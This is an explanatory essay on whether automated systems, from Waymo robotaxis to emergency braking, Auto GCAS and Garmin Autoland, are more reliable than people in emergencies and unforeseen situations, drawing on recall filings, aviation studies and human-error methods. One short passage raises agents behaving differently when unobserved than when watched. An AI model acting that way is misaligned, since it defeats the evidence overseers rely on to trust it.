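# Are automated systems more reliable than people in unforeseen situations and emergencies?

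## What does reliability mean when something unforeseen happens?

Reliability is how dependably a person or a machine does a job. Engineers have long measured it in aircraft and nuclear plants, and the word now comes up wherever a machine takes over work in which a mistake can kill. Is the machine more dependable than the person it replaces, and does that still hold when something happens that nobody planned for? On May 8, 2026, an officer directing traffic by hand waved to a stop a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. The taxi stopped, briefly lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and then rolled forward into a collision. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives that sequence from the company's recall filing, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms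 the outline. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, points out that Waymo also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both accounts can be true, and whether the cars count as reliable depends on how reliability is defined.

### Reliability and its four parts

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is empty unless it comes with a definition of failure, the range of conditions it covers, and evidence. Reliability can then be defined as the probability of acting acceptably over a stated range of situations and a stated amount of use. For example, the claim "These brakes are 99.9% reliable" is incomplete without the number of stops, the kind of roads, and a definition of brake failure.

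Whether a system seems reliable can depend on what counts as a failure. Rivers reports that Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes eleven times between October 1 and November 9, 2026, and the company says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. By that account, there were no failures if only crashes count, but eleven if entering a lane where people may be working counts. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, takes the stricter view. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he treats a dangerous event that happens to end well as a safety problem, because good luck will not last as a fleet grows. This seems right for rare events, since actual harm is too infrequent to learn much from and near misses provide most of the available information.

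Doing nothing can also be a success or a failure. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an AI system detects that it lacks the grounds for a conclusion and passes the case to a human. That makes sense for a system that gives advice, but whether a driverless car is right to stop depends on where it stops. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, complained to developers that driverless cars had blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters.

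Safety engineers divide reliability into several properties. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control and found four that recur. Consistency means doing the same thing each time the same situation occurs. Robustness means maintaining performance when conditions are unusual. Predictability means that someone, or the system itself, can tell in advance when the system is likely to fail. Safety, as the paper uses the term, means that the damage stays within bounds when the system does fail.

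Suppose an engineer could restage the scene with the hidden officer a hundred times. If the car rolled forward every time, it would be perfectly consistent. If it waited in clear weather but rolled forward in drizzle, it would lack robustness. If its software flagged low confidence before each mistake, the failures would be predictable. If the car always rolled slowly and only dented a bumper, the failures would be limited in severity.

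Rabanser and colleagues turn these properties into scores for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions. The robustness score is the success rate under disturbed conditions divided by the success rate under normal ones, capped at 1. The testers chose the disturbances, such as a tool that times out or a reworded instruction, so a high score is good evidence about those disturbances and much weaker evidence about any others. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that behaves well 99 times in 100 and does the worst possible harm the other time still scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. For that reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall average and treat any worsening in it separately.

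### Consistency is not correctness

Machines usually deserve the praise they often get for consistency, but a consistent machine can still be wrong every time. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times, taking the share *p* of runs that succeed, and computing (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1, while an agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64. They wanted to measure repeatability independently of ability, so a high score does not show that an agent is dependable.

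Statistics has an exact way of putting the point. Take a set of judgements, each of which misses the true value by some error. Bias is the average of those errors. Noise is their scatter around that average, measured as a standard deviation. Write each error as *b* + *d*, where *b* is the bias and *d* is what remains, so that the *d*'s average to zero. The square of the error is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Average this over all the judgements and the middle term vanishes, which leaves

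mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Consistency removes noise but not bias. Suppose a machine and a person each have to stop a car at a line. The machine always stops 5 metres short, so its bias is 5, its noise is 0, and its average squared error is 25. The person stops at the line on average but with a scatter of 4 metres, so the bias is 0, the noise is 4, and the average squared error is 16. By this measure, the person is more accurate than the machine despite being less consistent. If the person's scatter were 6 metres, their average squared error would be 36, and the machine would be more accurate.

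An engineer who measures the machine's 5-metre bias can subtract it and make the machine perfect. But measuring a bias requires cases in which somebody knows the right answer, and there are none for a situation that nobody has met. Squared error shows why consistency is not enough, but it treats a miss in one direction as being as bad as a miss in the other. If there is a cliff beyond the line, the machine that stops 5 metres short never goes over it. The person, if the scatter follows a bell curve, overshoots the line half the time, and by more than 4 metres about one time in six. The machine can therefore be the safer driver despite its larger squared error.

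### Rare, unforeseen, urgent and private situations

A rare situation can still be foreseen. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane that might be impassable. The engineers had evidently anticipated floods, since the software could detect one, but the car's response was wrong.

An unforeseen situation is of a kind that nobody listed in advance. Whether an event counts as unforeseen therefore depends on how finely the kinds are described, since every event is new if described in enough detail. Hand signals were certainly on Waymo's list, since Leftlane News' *Waymo van successfully navigates intersection with broken traffic light [Video]* (2019) describes one of its vans following an officer's gestures seven years before the crash, but an officer who disappears behind passing traffic may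 not have been. A sensible test is whether the description on the list is detailed enough to determine the right response. Koopman gives an example in which every object is familiar but the right response depends on how they are combined. A person stands with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross if necessary, and go on. If the pole is loose, the person is a construction worker and the car should stay where it is until the sign turns.

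The industry calls such situations "edge cases", usually meaning rare situations at or beyond the limits of what a system was designed or trained for. Koopman prefers to define the term by the training data, the recorded examples from which a machine-learning system derives its behaviour. Anything missing or scarce in that data is an edge case, however common it is on the street. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) makes the same idea precise by defining a "corner case" as an observation whose probability in the training data is close to zero. Fog therefore stops being a corner case once the data includes enough of it. NHTSA (2026) insisted in its July letter that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme edge cases. That is plainly true of the street, but a scene that is ordinary there can still be scarce in the data. A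 developer who answers the regulator by calling such scenes edge cases is describing a gap in the system's training, which does not excuse that gap.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the situations it meets in use. Koopman gives the example of a car trained on dry and wet roads. The software may treat a damp road as either, but its training gives it no basis for responding to a frozen one. More data would help in both cases, but only up to a point, because odd situations can form what statisticians call a heavy tail, in which each kind is negligible alone but together they are common. If there were 10,000 kinds of odd situation, each occurring at random once in ten million miles on average, a car would meet one about every thousand miles, yet a training set of a million miles would contain no example of roughly nine kinds in ten.

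A situation can also be an emergency or private, whether or not it is novel. In an emergency, serious harm is imminent and there is little time to act. In a private situation, the agent, human or machine, is unobserved or has reason to think it is. Privacy matters because most records of good behaviour come from situations in which the agent was being observed.

One event can have any mixture of these properties. For a nurse on a hospital ward, giving a routine dose is neither urgent nor unforeseen. A cardiac arrest is an emergency, but every hospital has a drill for it. A new infusion pump that shows the previous patient's prescription may be unforeseen, but it isn't urgent if the nurse notices it while setting up. The same fault during a cardiac arrest is both unforeseen and an emergency. Each of these four events can happen with colleagues present or while the nurse is alone, which makes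 eight combinations. Driving scenarios also vary in this way. Schmidt and colleagues classify some as absent from the training data and dangerous, some as absent and harmless, and some as well represented but still dangerous.

### Where, and how often

Every machine has an operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, tasks or other conditions for which somebody has approved it. Changing the domain changes the reliability figure, even if the machine stays the same. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim remedy for the flooding problem. This was responsible, but it also means that the cars' later record would contain fewer hard cases, while the record for human drivers would still include accidents in the rain. A fair comparison has to use the same operating domain for the cars and the human drivers.

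Measuring reliability also requires exposure, meaning the miles, hours or cases over which failures are counted. Pan and colleagues complain that incident reports rarely include it, and that counts without exposure are not rates. The choice of exposure greatly affects how the eleven closed-lane incidents look. To use invented denominators, eleven failures in ten million freeway miles would seem like very few, but eleven in the first twenty closed lanes the cars met would be a very high failure rate. Both could describe the same fleet, and only the second matters to someone working in a closed lane.

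By the same arithmetic, a system can be safer than people on average but more dangerous in one kind of situation. Suppose that human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, two of them at junctions where police direct the traffic, and that a driverless fleet has five over the same distance, four of them at such junctions. The fleet has 95% fewer serious crashes overall but twice as many at those junctions.

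### Compared with whom?

Arguments about people and machines often switch between three arrangements: the machine alone, the person alone, and the two together. According to Koopman, robotaxis are an example of the third, though they look like machines working alone. A car in difficulty can call on a remote assistant, who views the scene through the car's sensors and helps decide what to do. The safety record therefore reflects the work of both, and may overstate what the software could do unaided. It also may not carry over to emergencies, because the assistant can need tens of seconds to understand what is happening.

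The human benchmark is just as hard to define. The average driver includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading a text message. An alert driver is sober, awake and watching the road. An expert has training for the situation at hand, as an ambulance driver has for driving fast through traffic. A machine can beat the average simply because it is never drunk. That would save lives, and the average is the right benchmark for deciding whether machines should replace the drivers now on the road. But beating the average is little evidence that a machine understands a strange scene better than a person does, and the alert driver is a fairer benchmark for that question.

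In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls first meeting a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Hogan didn't know what it was, but slowed down and stayed back. A Waymo caught behind one tried to get past. One driver's memory doesn't show how often confused people do something worse, but it does show that whether a situation is unforeseen depends on who meets it. The manoeuvre is routine for the highway patrol but was new to Hogan, who coped by relying on a general sense of what flashing lights mean.

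"Machines are more reliable than people" therefore bundles together several claims, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the rest:

- Over all its ordinary use, the machine fails less often than a stated human benchmark. Failure rates would settle this, provided that the exposure and the operating domain match.
- The machine responds in the same way whenever the same situation comes up. Repeated runs can establish that, and they leave open whether the response is any good.
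- It does better in rare situations that are on the list. The evidence has to count failures per flood or per hand signal, since a rate per mile will bury them.
- It does better in emergencies. The people in the comparison must face the same time pressure, and harmful interventions must count along with the rescues.
- It does better in unforeseen situations. Only cases that the designers did not choose can bear on this, such as surprises in service or tests that outsiders wrote and kept secret.
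- It behaves as well in private as under observation. This requires some way of comparing the two without the agent being able to tell them apart.
- A person and a machine together do better than either alone. Someone has to measure the pair, because the separate records do not add up to it.

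## How reliable are people in emergencies?

People often make mistakes, but their mistakes very rarely kill anyone. *Humans are very reliable agents* (Alyssa Vance, 2022) gives rough estimates of how rarely this happens. The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one decision in 10 billion ends in a death. Before the pandemic, around 40 million commercial flights a year led to only a handful of fatal crashes. If a pilot has 100 chances to crash on each flight, the rate is about one in a billion. For comparison, Vance cites text-generating models from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory studying worst-case performance, which failed about three times in 100,000.

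Nobody has measured how many decisions drivers make per mile, and the result depends directly on the assumed 100. With one decision per mile, the rate becomes one in 100 million. One commenter on the post objected that few driving decisions are life-or-death, because a driver can usually correct a bad one with the next. Others gave part of the credit to the engineers who build roads and cars that tolerate mistakes, and pointed out that if people could not do a job safely, it would probably not exist in its present form. These are good objections to treating the figure as a measure of human skill, but the death rate is still low, and a machine that takes over the driving has to match it.

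Ivan Vendrov replied that it is unfair to compare accuracy in classifying things with accuracy in avoiding catastrophe. He thought that people were probably already worse than deep-learning systems at making sense of an image in under a second, but that they were good at acting cautiously when they met something new, like a driver who slows down for an odd shape in the road. Hogan did this at the rolling roadblock. Vendrov guessed that even an ordinary program for reading handwritten digits could make no more than one error in a million if it could answer "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of the digits. Another commenter doubted that this would carry over to harder tasks.

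Vendrov's point explains much of the driving record, but it also suggests that the record is not informative about every kind of emergency. Caution works when people have something safe to do while they work out what is happening. A driver can usually slow down, but an airliner's crew has to keep flying the plane.

Vance's figures are also averages over ordinary use, which includes very few emergencies. Suppose one driving decision in 10 million is made in an emergency, and all fatal mistakes happen in emergencies. An overall rate of one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions would then mean that drivers make a fatal mistake in one of every 1,000 emergency decisions. If emergencies were a hundred times rarer, the same overall rate would mean a fatal mistake in one of every 10. The average is compatible with either, so answering the question requires evidence from emergencies themselves, and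 much of the best comes from nuclear power and aviation.

### Putting a probability on human error

Nuclear engineers developed methods called human reliability analysis to estimate how likely an operator is to make a mistake, just as they estimate how likely a pump is to fail. A human error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one.

One widely used method for estimating how likely people are to make mistakes is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s. The analyst first matches the job to one of a few generic kinds of task, each with its own error probability. For a completely familiar, well-designed and highly practised routine task, the probability is 0.0004, or 4 errors in 10,000 attempts. For a totally unfamiliar task that someone performs at speed with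 no real idea of the consequences, it is 0.55, which is over a thousand times as high.

The analyst then adjusts for conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier *m*, and the analyst judges what fraction *a* of its full effect applies. For each condition, the analyst multiplies the basic probability by 1 + (*m* − 1)*a*. For example, HEART gives a basic error probability of 0.003 for an operator who restores a system by following a procedure with some checking. Shortage of time has a maximum multiplier of 11, so half its effect multiplies the probability by 6, to 0.018. Unfamiliarity has a maximum multiplier of 17, so a quarter of its effect multiplies the probability by 5, to 0.09.

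Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the older method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), in a 1983 handbook for the American nuclear regulator. The analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up an error probability for each, adjusts it for stress and other influences, and combines the steps in a branching diagram of what can go right or wrong. The time available for diagnosis is especially important. In THERP's standard values, a control-room team is assumed to fail to diagnose an abnormal event within one minute, but the chance of failure falls to 1 in 10 within ten minutes and 1 in 1,000 within thirty.

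THERP also accounts for colleagues' influence on each other. If two pilots each miss a warning 1% of the time, independently, both will miss it once in 10,000 times. But if the second pilot tends to trust the first, both will miss it far more often. Under what THERP calls high dependence, if the first pilot misses the warning, the second has a (1 + 0.01)/2, or about 50%, chance of missing it too. Both then miss it about once in 200 times, so adding the second pilot only halves the rate of missed warnings.

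Good teams may avoid much of this. In ITU's *Can AI be made trustworthy?*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich draws on Berkeley research into air traffic controllers, nuclear operators and similar groups that stay highly reliable in dangerous work. Their members treat small anomalies as symptoms of a possible failure, junior people speak up, and in a crisis authority passes to whoever has the relevant expertise, regardless of rank. Dietterich concludes that experienced people are still more trustworthy than AI in a crisis. The research he cites supports a narrower claim, because it describes unusually good organisations and the habits associated with their reliability. It doesn't show that an individual would be as reliable as one of these teams.

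HEART and THERP are planning tools, and their numbers combine data with a lot of expert judgement. HEART gives a range of 0.35 to 0.97 around its estimate of 0.55. These numbers are compatible with Vance's. HEART's figure for even the most familiar kind of task is 4 million times her rate for drivers, but it measures errors, while hers measures deaths. Nearly all errors kill no one, because people correct them in time or their surroundings prevent the harm. In an emergency there is less time for either to happen.

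### Textbook and non-textbook emergencies

*The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) examines how airline crews cope with real emergencies. It separates 107 reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's confidential incident database, into "textbook" emergencies and others. A textbook emergency generally involves a single malfunction that crews have practised many times in a simulator and that has a good checklist.

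| | Textbook | Non-textbook | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled well | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| Not handled well | 3 | 79 | 82 |
| Total | 22 | 85 | 107 |

Things went well in 86% of the textbook emergencies and 7% of the others. In one of the textbook emergencies, a pilot shut down an engine for the first time in 20 years of flying and wrote that it felt like the thousandth time.

The 7% is not a success rate for pilots, as Burian and colleagues warn. The reports came from an earlier review, *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian and Barshi, 2003). Burian and Barshi searched reports from January 1999 to July 2000 for terms such as "emergency", found slightly over 250, and kept the 107 that were relevant. Pilots file these reports voluntarily, usually after something has gone badly, and nobody verifies them. Crews that handled an unusual fault well may never have filed a report.

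It is hard to believe that selective reporting explains the whole difference. The odds of a good result were about 6 to 1 in textbook emergencies and 1 to 13 in the others, which differ by a factor of about 83. If crews were equally good at both, successes in textbook emergencies would have to be about 83 times as likely to reach the database, relative to badly handled cases of the same kind, as successes in the others.

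The definitions are a more serious problem. "Not handled well" covers mistakes by other people, such as controllers, and faults in the materials that the crew had to use. But an emergency only counts as textbook if a good checklist exists for it. A crew that flew perfectly with a bad checklist would therefore tend to be counted as a non-textbook emergency that was not handled well. Burian and Barshi describe a crew who lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing and used a checklist written for flight. The plane ran off the end of the taxiway. The table is good evidence that the whole system of crew, training and paperwork copes much better with emergencies its designers expected, but it is weaker evidence of how well the pilots themselves would have improvised.

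There are nonetheless reasons to expect people to do worse under pressure. Burian and colleagues cite research showing that stress narrows attention, so a pilot may stare at one instrument and miss another that matters. Stress also reduces working memory, the ability to hold and use information in the mind, which makes it harder to diagnose a problem from conflicting clues. One crew struggled to read a checklist at night and realised only later that they should have turned on the cockpit lights sooner. Practised physical skills suffer much less, so a frightened pilot may still fly the plane accurately while failing to work out what is wrong with it.

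Crews sometimes have little time to consult written procedures in an emergency. In 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 as it levelled off at 24,000 feet. The crew landed 13 minutes later. They estimated that they had completed all or much of 17 checklists, mostly from memory, and one of them recalled having time to consult the printed emergency checklists only twice.

### What surprise does

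Unlike incident reports, an experiment can compare how the same pilots handle an emergency when they know it is coming and when they don't. In *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams describe testing eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The emergencies were ones that airlines already require pilots to practise. Each pilot faced them both in the form familiar from training and in less predictable circumstances, closer to how they might arise on a real flight.

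When the emergencies were presented as in routine tests, all eighteen pilots responded well and in much the same way. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, the pilots responded more slowly and less appropriately, and their responses varied widely. Since the pilots and the emergencies were the same, a lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference. The routine tests had shown that pilots could carry out a response once they knew which one to give, but had shown much less about whether they could recognise the problem and choose the response themselves.

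The study tested only eighteen pilots, all in one type of aircraft and in a simulator rather than a real flight. But people in a simulator generally expect something to go wrong, so a real emergency would probably surprise them more. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, also warns that a startled pilot can abandon a well-learned procedure for the first thing that comes to mind.

Training can help. In another simulator experiment, pilots whose practice had been unpredictable and varied were better at applying what they had learned to an unexpected problem, though they did no better than other pilots in the control tests. Most training has not been like this. Burian and colleagues found that simulator sessions often give a crew one malfunction after another and reset before the crew has dealt with the consequences, and that crews rarely if ever face a problem that has no checklist.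 A good record in such sessions is therefore mainly evidence of how well a pilot handles foreseen emergencies.

### The rescues that nobody counts

Analysts find human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, but Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) argue in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* that this figure leaves out everything people do to prevent accidents. If pilots caused 80 accidents and prevented 10,000, human error would still account for most of the accidents that happened. In a 2016 plan for flying taxis, Uber concluded from the frequency of human error that flying would be safer without pilots, and called for full autonomy as quickly as possible.

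In a story about the statistician Abraham Wald, Allied analysts in the Second World War mapped the bullet holes in bombers that returned from missions, and at first wanted to put armour where the holes were. Wald saw that it should go where there were none, because planes hit in those places had not come back. Aviation has the opposite gap in its data, because investigators study the few flights that crash and hardly anyone studies the millions in which a crew noticed a problem and dealt with it.

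*Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) estimates how many malfunctions pilots manage for each accident involving human error. From 2007 to 2016, there were 244 million jet departures worldwide and 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of those accidents, it contributed to about 310. Pilots also manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, or 48.8 million flights. That works out to about 157,000 malfunctions managed for each accident involving human error. BALPA, the British pilots' union, uses this figure to argue that pilots intervene to keep flights safe 157,000 times for every pilot error that contributes to an accident.

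Holbrook called the calculation a thought experiment, and it should be treated as one. The 20% figure comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint body of American regulators and the airline industry, but Holbrook applied it to every jet flight in the world.

The larger problem is that some of the malfunctions crews manage would not have caused an accident anyway. In one of Burian and colleagues' examples, a warning light comes on at cruising altitude, the first officer runs a checklist, and the flight continues uneventfully. If only one malfunction in a thousand would have led to an accident had the crew done nothing, crews would have prevented 48,800 accidents, or 157 for each accident involving human error. The share would have to be as low as one in 157,000 for the two numbers to be equal. Nobody knows the true share, but it seems very likely that crews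 prevent many more accidents than they contribute to.

The ratio is also skewed because it counts every malfunction that crews handled, however minor, but only the errors that ended in accidents. Errors are common on safe flights too. By one estimate, crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. By that estimate, flights with such errors outnumber flights with managed malfunctions by more than three to one. Both comparisons use real observations, but neither measures how many accidents would happen without pilots.

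Even a perfect count of the emergencies that flight crews resolve would only compare crews with having no one at the controls. A machine built to replace the crew would handle many of the same malfunctions, particularly those for which a checklist exists. Comparing people with that machine would require knowing how many emergencies people resolve that it would not, and how many they cause or make worse that it would have handled, but no existing database records this.

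Holbrook and colleagues show that much of the work goes beyond the written procedures. Of more than ten million flights into 32 American airports, only 12.4% fully followed the published height and route profiles for their arrival. Three-quarters of the tower controllers they surveyed said that at least once a week they made a traffic decision the rules did not specify. Some of these deviations may be carelessness, and controllers may overstate how often they use their own judgment. But a machine that only followed the published procedures would be doing a different job from the one people do now.

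### US Airways flight 1549

US Airways flight 1549 is a well-known example of improvisation in an emergency. On January 15, 2009, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and both engines lost almost all their thrust at less than 3,000 feet. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took the controls while the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, began the checklist for a double engine failure. The checklist was written for a plane at cruising height, where a crew would have time to work through it, and the pilots did not get past the first of its three parts. Sullenberger judged that he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. All 155 people on board survived.

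The crew improvised only part of this. Engine failures and water landings were both foreseen events, and pilots train to keep flying the plane whatever else happens. But the combination was new, and nobody had written a procedure for it at that height. Sullenberger also started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, long before the checklist called for it. That kept the computers that prevent a stall fully working, so the plane's automation contributed to the success.

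American accident investigators later asked pilots to try returning to an airport in a simulator. Pilots who knew what was coming and turned at once reached a runway in 8 of 15 usable attempts. In one further attempt, the pilot turned after a 35-second delay, to allow for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, and failed to reach a runway. Landing on the river was therefore a sensible choice for a pilot who had no warning, even though one who knew what was coming might have got back to LaGuardia.

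One safe landing on the river proves that a crew can do it, but gives almost no information about how often crews would. Even if only one crew in twenty could have landed safely, there was a 5% chance of this outcome. The case is also famous because it ended well, so it isn't a random sample of double engine failures.

Larger collections of cases have the same weakness when researchers choose the cases by outcome. In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) studied fourteen accidents in which crews had prevented a worse outcome, in some cases after automation had failed. They found that good crews knew when to depart from a procedure and could work out a solution by trial and error when no procedure existed. They also say that calmness, persistence and a military flying background helped. A sample of only successes can't show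 that these traits helped, since crews who crashed may have been just as calm.

*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) also covers failures. It reviews five accidents selected by the Federal Aviation Administration, including flight 1549 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Experienced crews made well-reasoned and well-timed decisions, and time pressure appeared to make responses worse. Chandra and colleagues call their inferences somewhat speculative, and the effects of crew experience and problem difficulty cannot be separated using five very different accidents.

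Comparing crews who faced similar emergencies is more informative, as Sarter and colleagues do for losses of power in both engines. Their examples include TransAsia Airways flight 235, which crashed in Taipei in 2015. One of its two engines failed shortly after take-off, an emergency that every airline pilot practises, and the captain shut down the working one by mistake.

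## How reliable are machines built to act in emergencies?

A device designed for emergencies probably started the emergency on TransAsia flight 235. If an engine loses power during take-off, the device turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air, which reduces drag, and increases the power of the other engine. Taiwan's accident investigators concluded that a faulty electrical signal had probably set off the device while the engine was still working. The captain then shut down the other engine.

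Designers still have good reasons to give this job to a machine. A sensor can measure the loss of power, the right response is the same every time, and a crew a few hundred feet above the ground may be too slow to respond by hand. Most emergency machines do jobs like this, and some also take over when people cannot act at all. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a 2018 crash describes how an F-16 pilot on the Air Force's display team blacked out for about five seconds in a dive. He began moving the controls again about one second before he hit the ground.

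### When to act

An emergency machine compares a measurement with a threshold and carries out a fixed response if the measurement crosses it. In a car approaching a stationary one, for example, radar or a camera measures the distance and the closing speed. At 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour, a car whose brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 30 metres before braking, so must notice the danger at least 55 metres away. If the driver hasn't noticed it by then, only the machine can still prevent the crash, and it must start braking at least 25 metres away.

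Because the machine reacts quickly, it can also wait longer before braking. At 55 metres, an attentive driver may be about to brake or change lanes, so automatic braking would often be unnecessary. By 25 metres, an attentive driver would usually have acted, so automatic braking is much more likely to be needed.

Designers have to trade off missed activations against false ones, which can themselves cause crashes. For instance, if a car brakes hard for a shadow, the car behind may run into it. Let *M* be the harm that a correct activation prevents, *F* the harm that a false one does, and *p* the probability that the emergency is real. Acting is worthwhile when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false activation, the machine should act whenever the probability of a real emergency exceeds 1%.

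Real emergencies are so rare that a very sensitive machine's false activations can easily outnumber them. Suppose a driver without automatic braking would run into another car once every 500,000 miles, and passes ten objects per mile that a sensor could misread, such as overhead signs. A system that misreads only one object in 100,000 will brake unnecessarily every 10,000 miles, or fifty times for each crash it could prevent. Many drivers would switch it off, and then it would prevent no crashes. Fighter pilots tolerate interruptions even less. Air Combat Command's description of the F-16's ground-collision system puts the requirement to activate only when necessary before the requirement to prevent collisions.

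### Brakes, fighter jets and an automatic landing

Automatic emergency braking has the best evidence of any of these machines, because there are so many crashes to study. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the American government, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Vehicles with automatic braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49.1% less often than vehicles without it. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

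PARTS did not know how far each vehicle had travelled, so it estimated exposure from how often other vehicles ran into the back of it. Suppose that for every 100 times they are rear-ended, vehicles without automatic braking rear-end another vehicle 100 times, and vehicles with it do so 51 times. PARTS would then credit automatic braking with a 49% reduction in how often vehicles rear-end others. The actual analysis also adjusted for factors such as weather and the driver's age.

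This method assumes that automatic braking doesn't affect how often a vehicle is hit from behind. But false activations could cause such crashes, and the method would overstate the system's benefit by counting them as evidence of extra driving. If automatic braking increased those crashes by 5%, the true reduction would be about 47% instead of 49%. Only a very large increase would cancel the benefit, and PARTS cites comparisons based on miles travelled that support its method. However, the benefit when the system is on may be larger than estimated, because PARTS knew which vehicles had automatic braking but not whether drivers had switched it off.

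The benefit was smaller in bad weather and on poor road surfaces. PARTS suggests that it was also smaller for the worst crashes because these can involve high speeds, impaired drivers and other circumstances that the systems are not designed to handle. Braking for pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles reduced crashes by only 8.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6% to 13.2%. Designers expect pedestrians in the road, so even a foreseen emergency can be hard for a machine to handle. However, engineers can work on improving the response to emergencies they foresee. The reduction in rear-end crashes rose from 45.5% for vehicles of model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for those of 2021–2023.

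The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does a similar job in the air. According to *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, software compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes a rescue in which an instructor called on a student three times to recover from a dive. The jet fell about 2,000 feet in the last two seconds before the system pulled it up at 8,760 feet.

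Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tests the system, counts 34 F-16 crashes of the kind it is designed to prevent between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The saves are much stronger evidence than the malfunctions that Holbrook credited airline pilots with handling, most of which might have been harmless. Auto GCAS acts only when almost no time remains, so most of these cases would probably have ended in a crash without it, though some pilots might have pulled up a moment later.

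*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, claims that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Checking this would require counting not only the crashes it prevented but also those it failed to prevent and any it caused.

These devices depend on their sensors, as a crash in Michigan in December 2020 showed. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) found that an F-16 pilot had become disoriented at night and failed to recover from a dive. The jet did not have Auto GCAS, but it had an older device that warns the pilot to pull up. That device measured height above the ground with a radar on the underside of the jet. The dive was too steep for the radar to give a usable reading, so the pilot would have received no warning from it. Auto GCAS might not have saved him either. It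 relies on GPS, according to AFRL, and the pilot had reported that his GPS was not tracking any satellites.

Garmin's Autoland performs a longer task than either of these systems. It can choose an airport, fly a small aircraft there and land it when the pilot cannot. Sweeney and Ali (2025), in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system*, report that it was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, near Denver. The Federal Aviation Administration told AVBrief that it was investigating, but the details so far come mainly from the aircraft's operator. According to the operator, whose account appears in Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025), a twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet. The two pilots put on oxygen masks, the aircraft automatically began an emergency descent, and the pilots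 then let Autoland take over. The aircraft landed safely.

Both pilots were conscious and capable throughout, according to the operator, which corrected early news reports that a pilot could not fly (Aviation A2Z, 2025). The landing shows that the system can work outside a test, but not how it would do alone, because the two pilots were there to take over if it made a mistake. The operator praised their "exceptional judgment" (AIN, 2025). The case also shows how hard it is to choose what should trigger the system. A sensor can measure a loss of cabin pressure, but that is only indirect evidence that the pilots have passed out.

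### Rules that put the machine first

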